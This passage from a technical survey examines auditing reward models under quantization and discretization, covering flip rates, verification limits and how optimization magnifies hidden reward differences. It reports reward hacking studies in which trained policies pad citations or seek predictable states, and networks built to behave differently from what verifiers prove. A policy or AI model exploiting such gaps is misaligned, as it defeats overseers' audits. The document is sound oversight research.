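The paper's measurements are less dependable than its theorem. It reports a "decision flip rate" of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, but that figure covers everything outside the 68.2% that both versions got right, so it includes questions that both got wrong. Based on the reported accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the share that changed between right and wrong is 12.6% plus 2.8%, or 15.4%. It is doubtful that quantization caused even this change, since nearly all of it appears between the original and the mildest quantized versions, and accuracy then stays flat down to 4 bits. One model even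 gained 10 points at 8 bits. A difference in how the original and the copies were tested would explain this pattern better.

A model's calculations can also use lower precision, even when its stored weights are unchanged. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 4-bit calculation inside the attention layers of Qwen3-8B. The direct method changed 16.3% of the model's predictions on MMLU and lowered average accuracy across benchmarks by about 1 point. An auditor who has the developer's exact weights can therefore still be running a different function if the calculations use a different precision.

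### A noise model for flips

Shewale and colleagues describe quantization as random noise on the margin. Let $m$ be a pair's margin in BF16 and $m + \varepsilon$ its margin after quantization. Assume that $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the value of $m$. If $m$ is positive, the pair flips when $\varepsilon$ falls below $-m$, which has probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Negative margins are the mirror image, so

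$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

To find $\sigma$, one scores a set of pairs with both versions and takes the standard deviation of the changes in margin. An error that raises both responses' scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

For the Llama 1B model under NF4, $\sigma$ was 0.87. Consider two pairs:

- One has a margin of 0.5, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a 62% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The margin is 0.57 times $\sigma$, and the formula gives a 28% chance of a flip.
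- The other has a margin of 3, or a 95% chance of being preferred. That is 3.45 times $\sigma$, and the chance of a flip is about 1 in 3,500.

Shewale's group calls the region where $|m| < 2\sigma$ the vulnerability window. Across the 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 89% to 100% of flips fell inside it.

The formula overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 combinations, even when the researchers estimated $\sigma$ on one half of the pairs and counted flips in the other. For the Llama model, it predicted 7.3% and they observed 3.8%. In the combinations for which they report both numbers, the predicted rate was 1.3 to 2.5 times the observed rate.

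They leave the excess unexplained. Shrinking margins may account for part of it. Round-to-nearest shrank the 0.6B model's margins on one test set by about 41%. If quantization only multiplied every margin by 0.59, no pair would flip, but $\sigma$ would be positive and the formula would still predict flips. Shrinkage can't explain all of the excess, though, because a version of the noise model that allowed for shrinkage and a constant shift fitted new data better in only 17 of the 30 combinations.

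Shrinking the reward margins can matter to an auditor even where it doesn't change which response scores higher. If the developer trains with a KL penalty inside the reward, shrinking all the margins to 59% of their original size has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty coefficient $\beta$ about 1.7 times larger, so a policy trained on the copy would stay closer to the starting model.

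For judges that compare two responses directly, the formula can instead predict too few flips, as it did in two of six cases. Shewale and colleagues defined such a judge's margin as the difference between its logits for "A" and "B". The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B under round-to-nearest, with a predicted flip rate of 23.6% and an observed rate of 37.6%. Judges flipped even pairs with margins of $3\sigma$ to $5\sigma$, where a normal distribution predicts almost no flips, so a wide margin from a quantized judge is weak evidence that the original judge would prefer the same response.

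The best-supported finding is that pairs with smaller margins are more likely to flip. On RewardBench, a pair that flipped has a smaller margin than one that didn't about 93% of the time. Neither $\sigma$ nor the normal curve improves that ordering. Counting flips in a sample of 200 pairs estimated the overall flip rate on RewardBench with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for the noise model. On a set of mathematics problems, the noise model did slightly better, with an error of 0.2 points against 0.5 for counting, but a sample of 500 problems nearly closed that gap. The noise model had its clearest advantage when carried over from RewardBench to the mathematics problems, where it was off by 0.6 points, while the flip rate counted on RewardBench was off by 3.4.

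### Why small reward models are more exposed

Under NF4, the flip rate was 6.8% for the 0.6B Qwen3 model and 1.2% for the 8B model. Lower noise explains only part of this difference, since $\sigma$ was only about a third smaller for the 8B model. The ratio of $\sigma$ to the spread of the model's margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, so the larger model's margins must have been roughly twice as widely spread. On a pool of RewardBench pairs and mathematics problems, 24.9% of the small model's comparisons lay in the vulnerability window, compared with 7.0% of the large model's.

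Quantization also saves the least on small models. A developer can lower scoring costs by combining a small reward model with 4-bit weights, but the flip rates suggest that this is the worst combination when an audit of one version needs to apply to the other.

### What best-of-64 returned

A flip rate on benchmark pairs doesn't measure how often users would get a different output. Shewale and colleagues tested how often the selected output changed, using 1,000 mathematics problems with 64 candidate solutions each. For each problem, the BF16 and 4-bit versions of a reward model each selected their highest-scoring solution from the same 64. The table excludes changed selections that involved a tie for first place.

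| Reward model and quantizer | Flips on RewardBench | Accuracy change on RewardBench | Different solution chosen | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | 3.0% | −0.60 | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM 2B, round-to-nearest | 5.0% | −0.84 | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama 1B, NF4 | 4.0% | −0.03 | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 1B, GPTQ | 9.2% | −4.22 | 42.7% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, NF4 | 6.8% | −2.08 | 47.7% | 7.1% |
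| Qwen3 0.6B, round-to-nearest | 12.3% | −4.96 | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Quantizing the Llama model to NF4 changed its benchmark accuracy by a single pair, but it changed the selected solution for a third of the problems. Small flip rates can have this effect because the selection depends on the top few of 64 candidates, whose scores are close together. Final answers changed much less often than selections because most of the newly selected solutions reached the same answer through different steps.

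How reassuring that is depends on the task. In mathematics, two solutions with the same answer are nearly interchangeable, even if they are worded differently. Essays and advice have no final answer to check, and a different selection gives the user a different text. Even in mathematics, answers changed on 7.2% of the harder problems and 1.8% of the easier ones for the Llama model under NF4.

It is unclear whether the quantized versions chose worse responses. For that Llama model, BF16 selections were correct 0.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.7. An auditor could probably use the copy to estimate how often best-of-64 gives a right answer in mathematics, but could not use it to predict which response the system will return.

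The BF16 reference also produced ties. It gave the 64 solutions to a problem only 32 to 39 distinct scores, and 12–15% of problems had a tie for the highest score. BF16 has few significant digits, so neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The "full-precision" reward is therefore already rounded, and an auditor who reran the model at higher precision would see preferences that the developer's system did not have.

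Rescoring close comparisons in BF16 recovers much of the accuracy lost to quantization. With 32 candidates per problem, quantizing the 0.6B model by round-to-nearest lowered its accuracy by 0.99 percentage points. Rescoring the quarter of comparisons with the smallest margins recovered 0.79 points. In Shewale and colleagues' tests with a larger model as the second scorer, rescoring the highest-scoring candidates did at least as well.

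### Persuasive wrong answers

To test a harder case than ordinary candidates, Shewale's group had a language model write three wrong but persuasive solutions to each of 1,260 mathematics problems, then added one correct solution for each problem. A reward model counts as fooled if it ranks a wrong solution first. The table shows how many times a model became fooled after quantization and how many times it stopped being fooled.

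| Reward models | Quantizer | Newly fooled | No longer fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Skywork models under 8B | Round-to-nearest | 146 | 54 |
| Four Skywork models under 8B | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| Two GRM models | Round-to-nearest | 51 | 31 |
| Two GRM models | NF4 | 13 | 41 |

Round-to-nearest made the small Skywork models easier to fool. The 0.6B model contributed about half of the harmful flips, and was fooled 10.5% of the time after rounding, up from 5.9%. For the 8B model the counts were 10 and 7, so there was no clear effect. The harm was smaller in the GRM family and only just distinguishable from chance.

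NF4 is harder for auditors to account for, because it made the Skywork models easier to fool and the GRM models harder to fool. Its effects were also opposite for two judges with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. So an auditor can't correct for quantization by assuming that the original is a bit more robust than the copy, because sometimes it is less robust.

The effect of quantization also depends on how convincing the wrong solutions are. When the group rebuilt the test with a much stronger writer and kept only the most convincing wrong solutions, no model showed a significant change. The BF16 versions already scored those solutions above the correct ones, so quantization could cause few new errors. The cases vulnerable to quantization are those where a wrong answer scores just below the right one.

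### Proofs about the original network

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves properly for every input in some region, not just the examples in a test, but the proof may not hold after even slight rounding. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) checked whether small changes to an image could make a network misread a handwritten digit. They compared proofs about the network with real-valued weights against an exact analysis of its quantized versions. For 25.0% of the 244 images, the real-valued network was provably safe but an attack existed on the 6-bit version. At 10 bits, this happened for 0.4% of the images.

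A copy with more bits isn't always safer, because rounding can push a value up at one precision and down at the next. The number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, to 0.25 with two and to 0.375 with three. If a network's safety requires this number to exceed 0.3, the original and the copies with one and three digits pass, but the copy with two digits fails. An auditor who has verified a version with more bits and a version with fewer therefore can't assume that one in between is safe.

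Giacobbe and colleagues also studied a network that outputs a number, which is closer to a reward model. It predicted students' mathematics scores from personal details, and they calculated a limit on how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The limit was 15 points at 10 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. A reward model's dependence on a feature it should ignore might likewise be larger in the copy than in the original, or smaller, in which case an audit of the copy would underestimate it. Average error would not reveal the difference.

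The obvious remedy is to verify the quantized network itself, but this takes much longer as the number of bits increases. For the digit network, which had 890 neurons, the median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient solution.

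Another option is to prove a limit on how much the two versions' outputs can differ, which is what an auditor with a copy would want. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such limits by tracking the range of values that each neuron could take in both networks. The method takes under half a second on average for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 weights, but the smallest reward model in Shewale's tests is over 40,000 times larger. The limits also loosen quickly as the inputs are allowed to vary more. The guaranteed range for the error was 1.4 wide on average when each input could vary by 0.012 in either direction, and 706 wide when it could vary by 0.10.

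Some network designs allow a simpler guarantee. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) gives a single check on the change in the weights that shows whether a network of this type will still settle on one stable output. In the paper's experiments, copies with 3 and 4 bits failed to settle, and copies with 5 or more bits succeeded. The guarantee does not show whether a copy will keep two outputs in the same order.

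A proof about a reward model may not hold when the model runs, even if its weights are unchanged. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them. An honest developer would have no reason to build such a reward model, but an auditor who doesn't trust the developer would need to test the reward model on the hardware and software that trained the policy.

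## How optimization magnifies differences the auditor cannot see

Training pushes a policy towards whatever the optimized reward scores highly, even if no auditor has examined it. The reward shown to auditors can therefore be close to the optimized one on almost every input and still predict poorly what the policy learns. The effect of a small difference depends on whether it is small on every input or only on average, and on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates.

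### A limit on what the policy can lose

Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in any state. A policy's return adds up its rewards over time, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The returns of one policy under the two rewards can then differ by at most

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

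An auditor also wants to know how well a policy trained on the optimized reward does on the displayed one. Write $J$ for the return under the optimized reward, $\hat J$ for the return under the displayed reward, and $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ for the policies that are best for each. The policy's regret under the displayed reward is the amount by which it falls short of $\hat\pi$. An argument that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out for approximate models of an environment splits this regret into three parts:

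$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi^*) = \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The outer brackets each compare one policy's returns under the two rewards, so neither can exceed $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle bracket can't be positive because $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the optimized reward. If training produces a policy whose return under that reward is below the best by some amount, the limit on the sum of the brackets rises by the same amount.

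With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. Rounding every reward to the nearest tenth gives $\epsilon = 0.05$, so the policy loses at most 10.

A loss close to 10 is possible, even though rounding can't reverse the order of two single scores. Suppose route A earns 0.551 at every step, which the display rounds to 0.6. Route B earns 0.549 at most steps, which rounds to 0.5, and 0.649 at every 25th step, which rounds to 0.6. Route B has the higher average, 0.553, so the policy takes it. But its displayed average is 0.504, and its displayed return is about 9.6 lower than route A's.

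The limit applies only to the policy's score, and two policies with nearly equal returns can behave very differently. If a language model's reward includes a KL penalty, its behaviour can also be limited. The best policy weights each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so changing every score by at most $\epsilon$ changes each weight, and the normalizing total, by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$. No response's probability can therefore change by more than a factor of $e^{2\epsilon/\beta}$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is 2.7. With $\beta = 0.01$, it is about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit.

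### Average agreement and the states a policy seeks out

These limits depend on the largest difference between the two rewards over all states, which an auditor rarely knows. The auditor can calculate it directly when the reward is rounded on a fixed scale. For a soft tree, the bound depends on how decisively the gates route each input, and for a large quantized network there is no practical bound. In most cases the auditor can only score a sample with both rewards and report the average difference.

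Two rewards can be nearly equal on average and still differ greatly in some states. Suppose both rewards are 0.5 in all but one of 10,000 states, and that state earns 1 under the optimized reward and 0 under the displayed one. The average difference is 0.0001. If a policy can reach that state quickly and stay there, training will teach it to do so. Its return will be close to 100 under the optimized reward. Under the displayed reward, its return will be close to 0, when it would have earned 50 by staying anywhere else. An auditor who checks 1,000 states at random has a 10% chance of including that state.

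More generally, if the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the auditor samples it, the average difference over the policy's states is at most $C$ times the auditor's average. In this example $C$ is about 10,000, so when the auditor's average is 0.0001, the policy's can be as high as 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study reward hacking, in which a policy raises a proxy reward while doing worse on the true one. They argue that a uniform limit on the difference between the two rewards is unrealistic for many rewards. Their definition of a reasonable proxy requires only that it correlate with the true reward on the states some base policy visits and the actions it takes there. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlated well with short commutes when the cars drove roughly as people do. Once a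 policy optimized speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

Laidlaw's group studied badly chosen rewards, not discretized copies, but the mathematics requires only two reward functions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how far a correlation can be trusted as the policy moves. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy's states and actions, and let $c$ be their correlation there. If training raises the average optimized reward by $g$, the average displayed reward changes by at least

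$$c\,g - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits have shifted from the base policy's. If the policy visits only a share $q$ of the base policy's behaviour, in the same relative proportions, then $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$.

Suppose an auditor measures a correlation of 0.99 between the displayed and optimized rewards, and training raises the optimized reward by 2 standard deviations. If the policy has moved into behaviour that made up 10% of the base policy's output, the displayed reward must have risen by at least 1.66 standard deviations. For behaviour that made up 1%, it must have risen by at least 0.61. For 0.1%, it could have fallen by as much as 2.47. For behaviour the base policy never produced, the formula gives no guarantee.

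These are worst cases, and a discretized copy's error may be bounded. A hardened tree with leaf values between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1 anywhere, but an error of 1 is as large as the full range of its rewards.

### Over-optimization in language models

Reward over-optimization is the same problem seen over the course of training. The score a policy optimizes keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model labels the training pairs, a second reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the second model's scores.

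In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used this setup with current training methods. They trained policies with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward peaked and then collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. The learned reward's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards chance (50%). On a set of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 37.8% of the time before this training and 26.9% afterwards.

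The gold and learned rewards were separate networks, so their scores probably diverged faster than those of a reward and its discretized copy would. But the result shows that the agreement rate on the starting model's responses can be a poor predictor of agreement at the end of training.

### Group normalization and near-ties

A hidden difference can matter even if the policy never reaches unusual states. Suppose a soft tree sends four responses almost entirely to one leaf, which is worth 1. Their soft rewards are 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996. The hardened tree scores all four as 1, so all four advantages are zero. Under the soft reward, the mean is 0.9993 and the standard deviation is about 0.00022. GRPO therefore computes advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as it would for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

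Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In this example, a constant of $10^{-6}$ lowers the largest advantage only from 1.342 to 1.336, while $10^{-4}$ would lower it to 0.93. The reward's number format can remove the effect altogether. Just below 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a reward model that outputs BF16 would give all four responses a reward of exactly 1.

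The amplification also disappears if the group contains a clearly worse response. If the lowest reward is replaced with 0, the other three responses all get advantages of about 0.58, which differ by less than 0.001. Hidden differences therefore control the update mainly when every response in the group has the same displayed reward. Such groups are likely to become more common as the policy improves, because more of its responses reach the best leaf. The optimized reward still produces full-strength updates in these groups, where the displayed reward would produce none.

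When each group has two responses, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 3 or by 0.003.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect by treating each reward as a response's true quality plus noise. If the standard deviation within a group is 1 for quality and 0.1 for noise, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in reward. If the responses are nearly equal, with a standard deviation in quality of 0.05, the same noise accounts for 80%. Normalization scales the rewards in both groups to the same spread.

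They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts from ArenaHard. It made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was an exact 0 or 1. This pattern fits the noise analysis, but removing the division also changes the size of every update, so the comparison doesn't show that noise explains the whole gain.

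Image generators have a similar problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that reward models gave tightly clustered scores to images made from the same prompt. As training raised the scores from one reward model, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. They call the score differences inflated by normalization an "illusory advantage" and show that the gradient contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, which gives the size of a normalized update relative to an unnormalized one. The advantages don't grow without limit as scores cluster, because the differences between scores shrink along with the standard deviation.

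The proposed remedy replaces each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. This reduced the reward hacking, probably because the reward model compares similar images more reliably than it scores them, not because the remedy removed the amplification. If a group of four has a consistent ranking, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalizing them gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again.

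### A reward term that would round to zero

An experiment from July 2026 shows how far a small term can redirect a policy. In Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, language models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text. Success earned 10 and failure 0. Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the added reward was

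$$0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving 0.1 times the change in accuracy from start to finish. This total can't exceed 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for success. A display that rounds to whole numbers would show 10 for success and 0 for everything else.

Early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed. Their rewards then differed only because of the prediction term and an equally small penalty for invalid actions. Normalization turned these small differences into advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The advantages could be this large because the code normalized over every step of four attempts, a pool of up to 200 rewards, where one unusual value can lie far from the mean.

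The agents learned to seek out situations they could predict. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their success rate ended at 1.0%, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the prediction reward. Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the coefficient cancels between the numerator and denominator of the advantage. When Wang kept the prediction reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success rose to 51.6%. Keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%, which confirms that those groups caused much of the drop.

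Wang added this term on purpose, and the agents could easily learn to increase it. The difference between a reward and its discretized copy may be much harder to exploit. But the result shows that a developer can't assure an auditor that a hidden term is harmless just because it contributes almost nothing to the total.

### How small a change would reverse an update

Two rewards can rank responses identically but give the same response advantages of opposite sign, so that training encourages it under one and suppresses it under the other. Suppose three responses have optimized rewards of 1, 2 and 6, and displayed rewards of 1, 2 and 2.4. The second response's reward of 2 is below the optimized mean of 3, so training suppresses it. But 2 is above the displayed mean of 1.8, so an auditor would expect training to encourage it.

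Ono and colleagues developed a way to measure how fragile each sign is. Many reward models compute a list of numerical features $h$ for a response and multiply it by a final set of weights $w$ to get the score. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, the advantage before any division is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. The most efficient way to reverse the sign is to move the weights directly along $h_j - \bar h$, so the smallest change that brings the advantage to zero has length

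$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

With weights of (1, −0.5), a response that differs from its group's average by (0.3, 0.4) has an advantage of 0.1, and so does a response in another group that differs from its group's average by (0.1, 0). Changing the weights by a vector of length 0.2 can cancel the first advantage, but cancelling the second takes a vector of length at least 1. So a small advantage isn't always easy to cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change any signs, so the same $\Delta_j$ applies to GRPO.

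During training, Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by $1 - d/\Delta_j$, where $d$ is the size of the change they want to guard against. With $d = 0.1$, the first response keeps half of its advantage and the second keeps 90%. If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $d$, the multiplier is negative and the update is reversed. The method raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 60.0% on the summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter policy. It had the highest win rate in five of the six combinations of task and model, and did slightly worse than ordinary Dr. GRPO in the sixth.

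An auditor can use $\Delta_j$ to identify updates that a slightly different copy could reverse. If quantization moves the final weights by less than $\Delta_j$ and does not change the features, the sign stays the same. Quantization normally changes the features too, and then $\Delta_j$ only indicates how likely the sign is to stay the same. It is a reasonably good indicator for random changes to the whole reward model, where $\Delta_j$ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same.

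### Predicting how a policy will exploit a verifier

Some hidden differences do more harm than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit could identify the harmful ones before training. A language model had to explain the decisions of access-control rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, by citing the features responsible for each decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could compute the correct reasons exactly. The true reward favoured citing the responsible features and penalized citing irrelevant ones.

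They then built flawed verifiers, programs that compute the reward incorrectly in a known way. For each one, they measured the selection error, which is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each verifier for 150 steps. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two random seeds.

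| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Average score | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | too low | 0.641 |
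| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the citations are sufficient | 0.208 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | too high | 0.714 |

The verifier that checked only for sufficient citations couldn't detect padding, so the model learned to cite seven or eight of the ten features. The verifier's score rose to 0.940 while the true reward fell. A verifier with one rule missing scored explanations more than 0.3 too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and the models trained on it reached 0.875 and 0.840. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response the same score, so 137 of its 150 updates were zero. It therefore did less harm than its selection error would suggest.

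Verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, for the same amount of ranking error that reached the policy. Training makes overscored behaviour more common if the policy can produce it, whereas scoring good behaviour too low mostly means missing a chance to reinforce it.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated these experiments with different software and another model, the effects had the same direction but different sizes. The sufficiency verifier reduced true reward by about 0.22 in the original experiment and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repetitions. Selection error and the sign of the gap can therefore suggest how a policy will exploit a difference, but not how much true reward it will lose.

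An auditor could apply the same test by treating the optimized reward as the verifier and the displayed reward as the truth. But selection error leaves out pairs that the displayed reward scores equally, so the test would miss the hidden differences that group normalization amplifies most.

### When hidden differences average out

Some hidden differences do not push the policy in any consistent direction. Suppose each score includes a random error $\eta$ with mean zero that is unrelated to the response. The error directly adds $\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to an unnormalized update, and this term is zero on average. The average of 400 independent errors of the same typical size is typically a twentieth as large as a single error, so the errors move the policy only a little.

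Noise still weakens training, especially after normalization. If noise and real differences have equal variance, normalization leaves the real differences with about 71% of the strength they would have had alone. In the access-control experiment, misreading 5% of features affected about 40% of explanations, yet the policy finished only slightly below the weaker of the two runs on the exact reward. At 15%, it finished worse than it started. Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the normal rate, but the agents didn't collapse as they had with a term they could learn to increase.

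Whether this reassurance applies to a discretized copy depends on where the difference comes from. A judge that samples its grades adds random noise, but the gap between a soft and a hardened tree, or between a BF16 model and its 4-bit copy, is the same every time for the same response. A policy can exploit that gap if the gap follows a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as length. Differences due to quantization may often depend on exact wording and so behave much like noise in training, although they can still decide which of 64 candidates a user receives. The gap between a soft tree and its hardened copy is more likely to be learnable because it changes smoothly with the input. The vehicle that settled at a speed of 0.48, just outside the band that scored best under its hardened tree, was following such a gap.

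## Training the policy on the discretized reward

In most of the cases so far, a gap opened because the policy trained on one function while auditors read another. A developer can close that gap by training the policy on the discretized reward itself. Policy gradient methods allow this because they need only the reward's value for each response, not its slope. The gradient of the average reward is

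$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The parameters $\theta$ determine how often the policy produces each response. The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by the reward. It doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can jump from one value to another. Suppose a policy answers A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and B otherwise, and a pass-or-fail reward gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The reward for each answer doesn't change with $\theta$, but the average reward is $\sigma(\theta)$, which rises smoothly with $\theta$.

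Developers need a soft tree only while fitting the reward model, when gradient descent has to adjust thresholds and leaf values. They can then harden the tree and train the policy on the hardened version. That reward may be worse than the soft one, as it was in Kalra and Brown's gridworlds with interpolated leaves, but auditors can read the function that scored the policy. The policy can stay a neural network, which avoids the losses that Marton and colleagues found when they hardened tree policies. A KL penalty or group normalization would still change the tree's output.

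### Reward trees that are hard throughout

A developer can also do without a soft tree. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) builds trees in which each test compares one feature with one threshold and each leaf gives a fixed reward.

To build the tree, the algorithm first estimates a total score for each trajectory from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, then divides that score equally among the trajectory's steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall in it. For example, if a leaf contains 8 steps with a share of 1 from one trajectory and 2 steps with a share of 0 from another, its reward is 0.8. The algorithm tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that makes the shares within each leaf most alike, and repeats. At the end, it removes splits that improve the fit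 too little to justify a larger tree.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with about 600 comparisons each, which take a person roughly an hour to label. When a program labeled the comparisons using the true reward, the policies matched one trained directly on the true reward on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two. With labels from 62 people, the policies still succeeded on two tasks but failed on the other two.

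One failure was RoboCar, in which a car has to reach a goal, and the reason was visible in the tree. The best of its eight leaves gave 0.61 per step for being close to the goal, but another gave 0.25 per step for staying near the car's starting line and facing away from a distant goal. In one 200-step episode, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and earned about 51 by the tree's values. An episode in which the car reached the goal and spent 104 steps there earned about 63. Both ranked in the top tenth of episodes under the learned reward. The car always started facing the same way, so most successful examples showed it driving straight ahead, and the tree rewarded some of the habits that came with success.

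An auditor could have found this fault by reading the tree, and could have relied on the finding because the policy trained on that tree.

The display can still be out of date. In some of the experiments, people or a program labeled new trajectories while the policy was learning, and the algorithm revised the tree after each batch of labels (20 times in one RoboCar run). The policy therefore optimized a series of trees, and an auditor who wants to explain behavior it learned early needs the earlier versions as well as the final one.

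In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) turned to a harder problem, manoeuvring one simulated aircraft relative to another. They chose each split of the tree by how many of the comparisons it corrected, which improved most of their measures of performance. Trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural network rewards. Their agent chose actions by simulating many possible sequences and taking the one with the highest total reward, which also requires only the reward's values.

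### Fitting hard choices by gradient descent

Search works well for small trees that test one feature at a time. For larger structures, straight-through estimation lets gradient descent fit a hard model. The model computes its output with the hard choice, but training updates the parameters using the gradient of the soft version.

Suppose a reward is 1 when a feature $x$ is above a threshold $t = 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. A labeler prefers a state with $x = 0.45$ to one with $x = 0.2$. Both states score 0, so the reward gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and moving $t$ slightly doesn't change this. Training can still adjust $t$ if it keeps these hard scores but takes the slopes from a soft gate, $\sigma(10(x - t))$. Raising $t$ would lower the soft score of the preferred state at a rate of 2.35 and that of the other state at a rate of 0.45. At a margin of zero, the Bradley–Terry loss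 multiplies the difference between these rates by one half, so its slope with respect to $t$ is 0.95. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.405. The preferred state now scores 1 and the other still scores 0.

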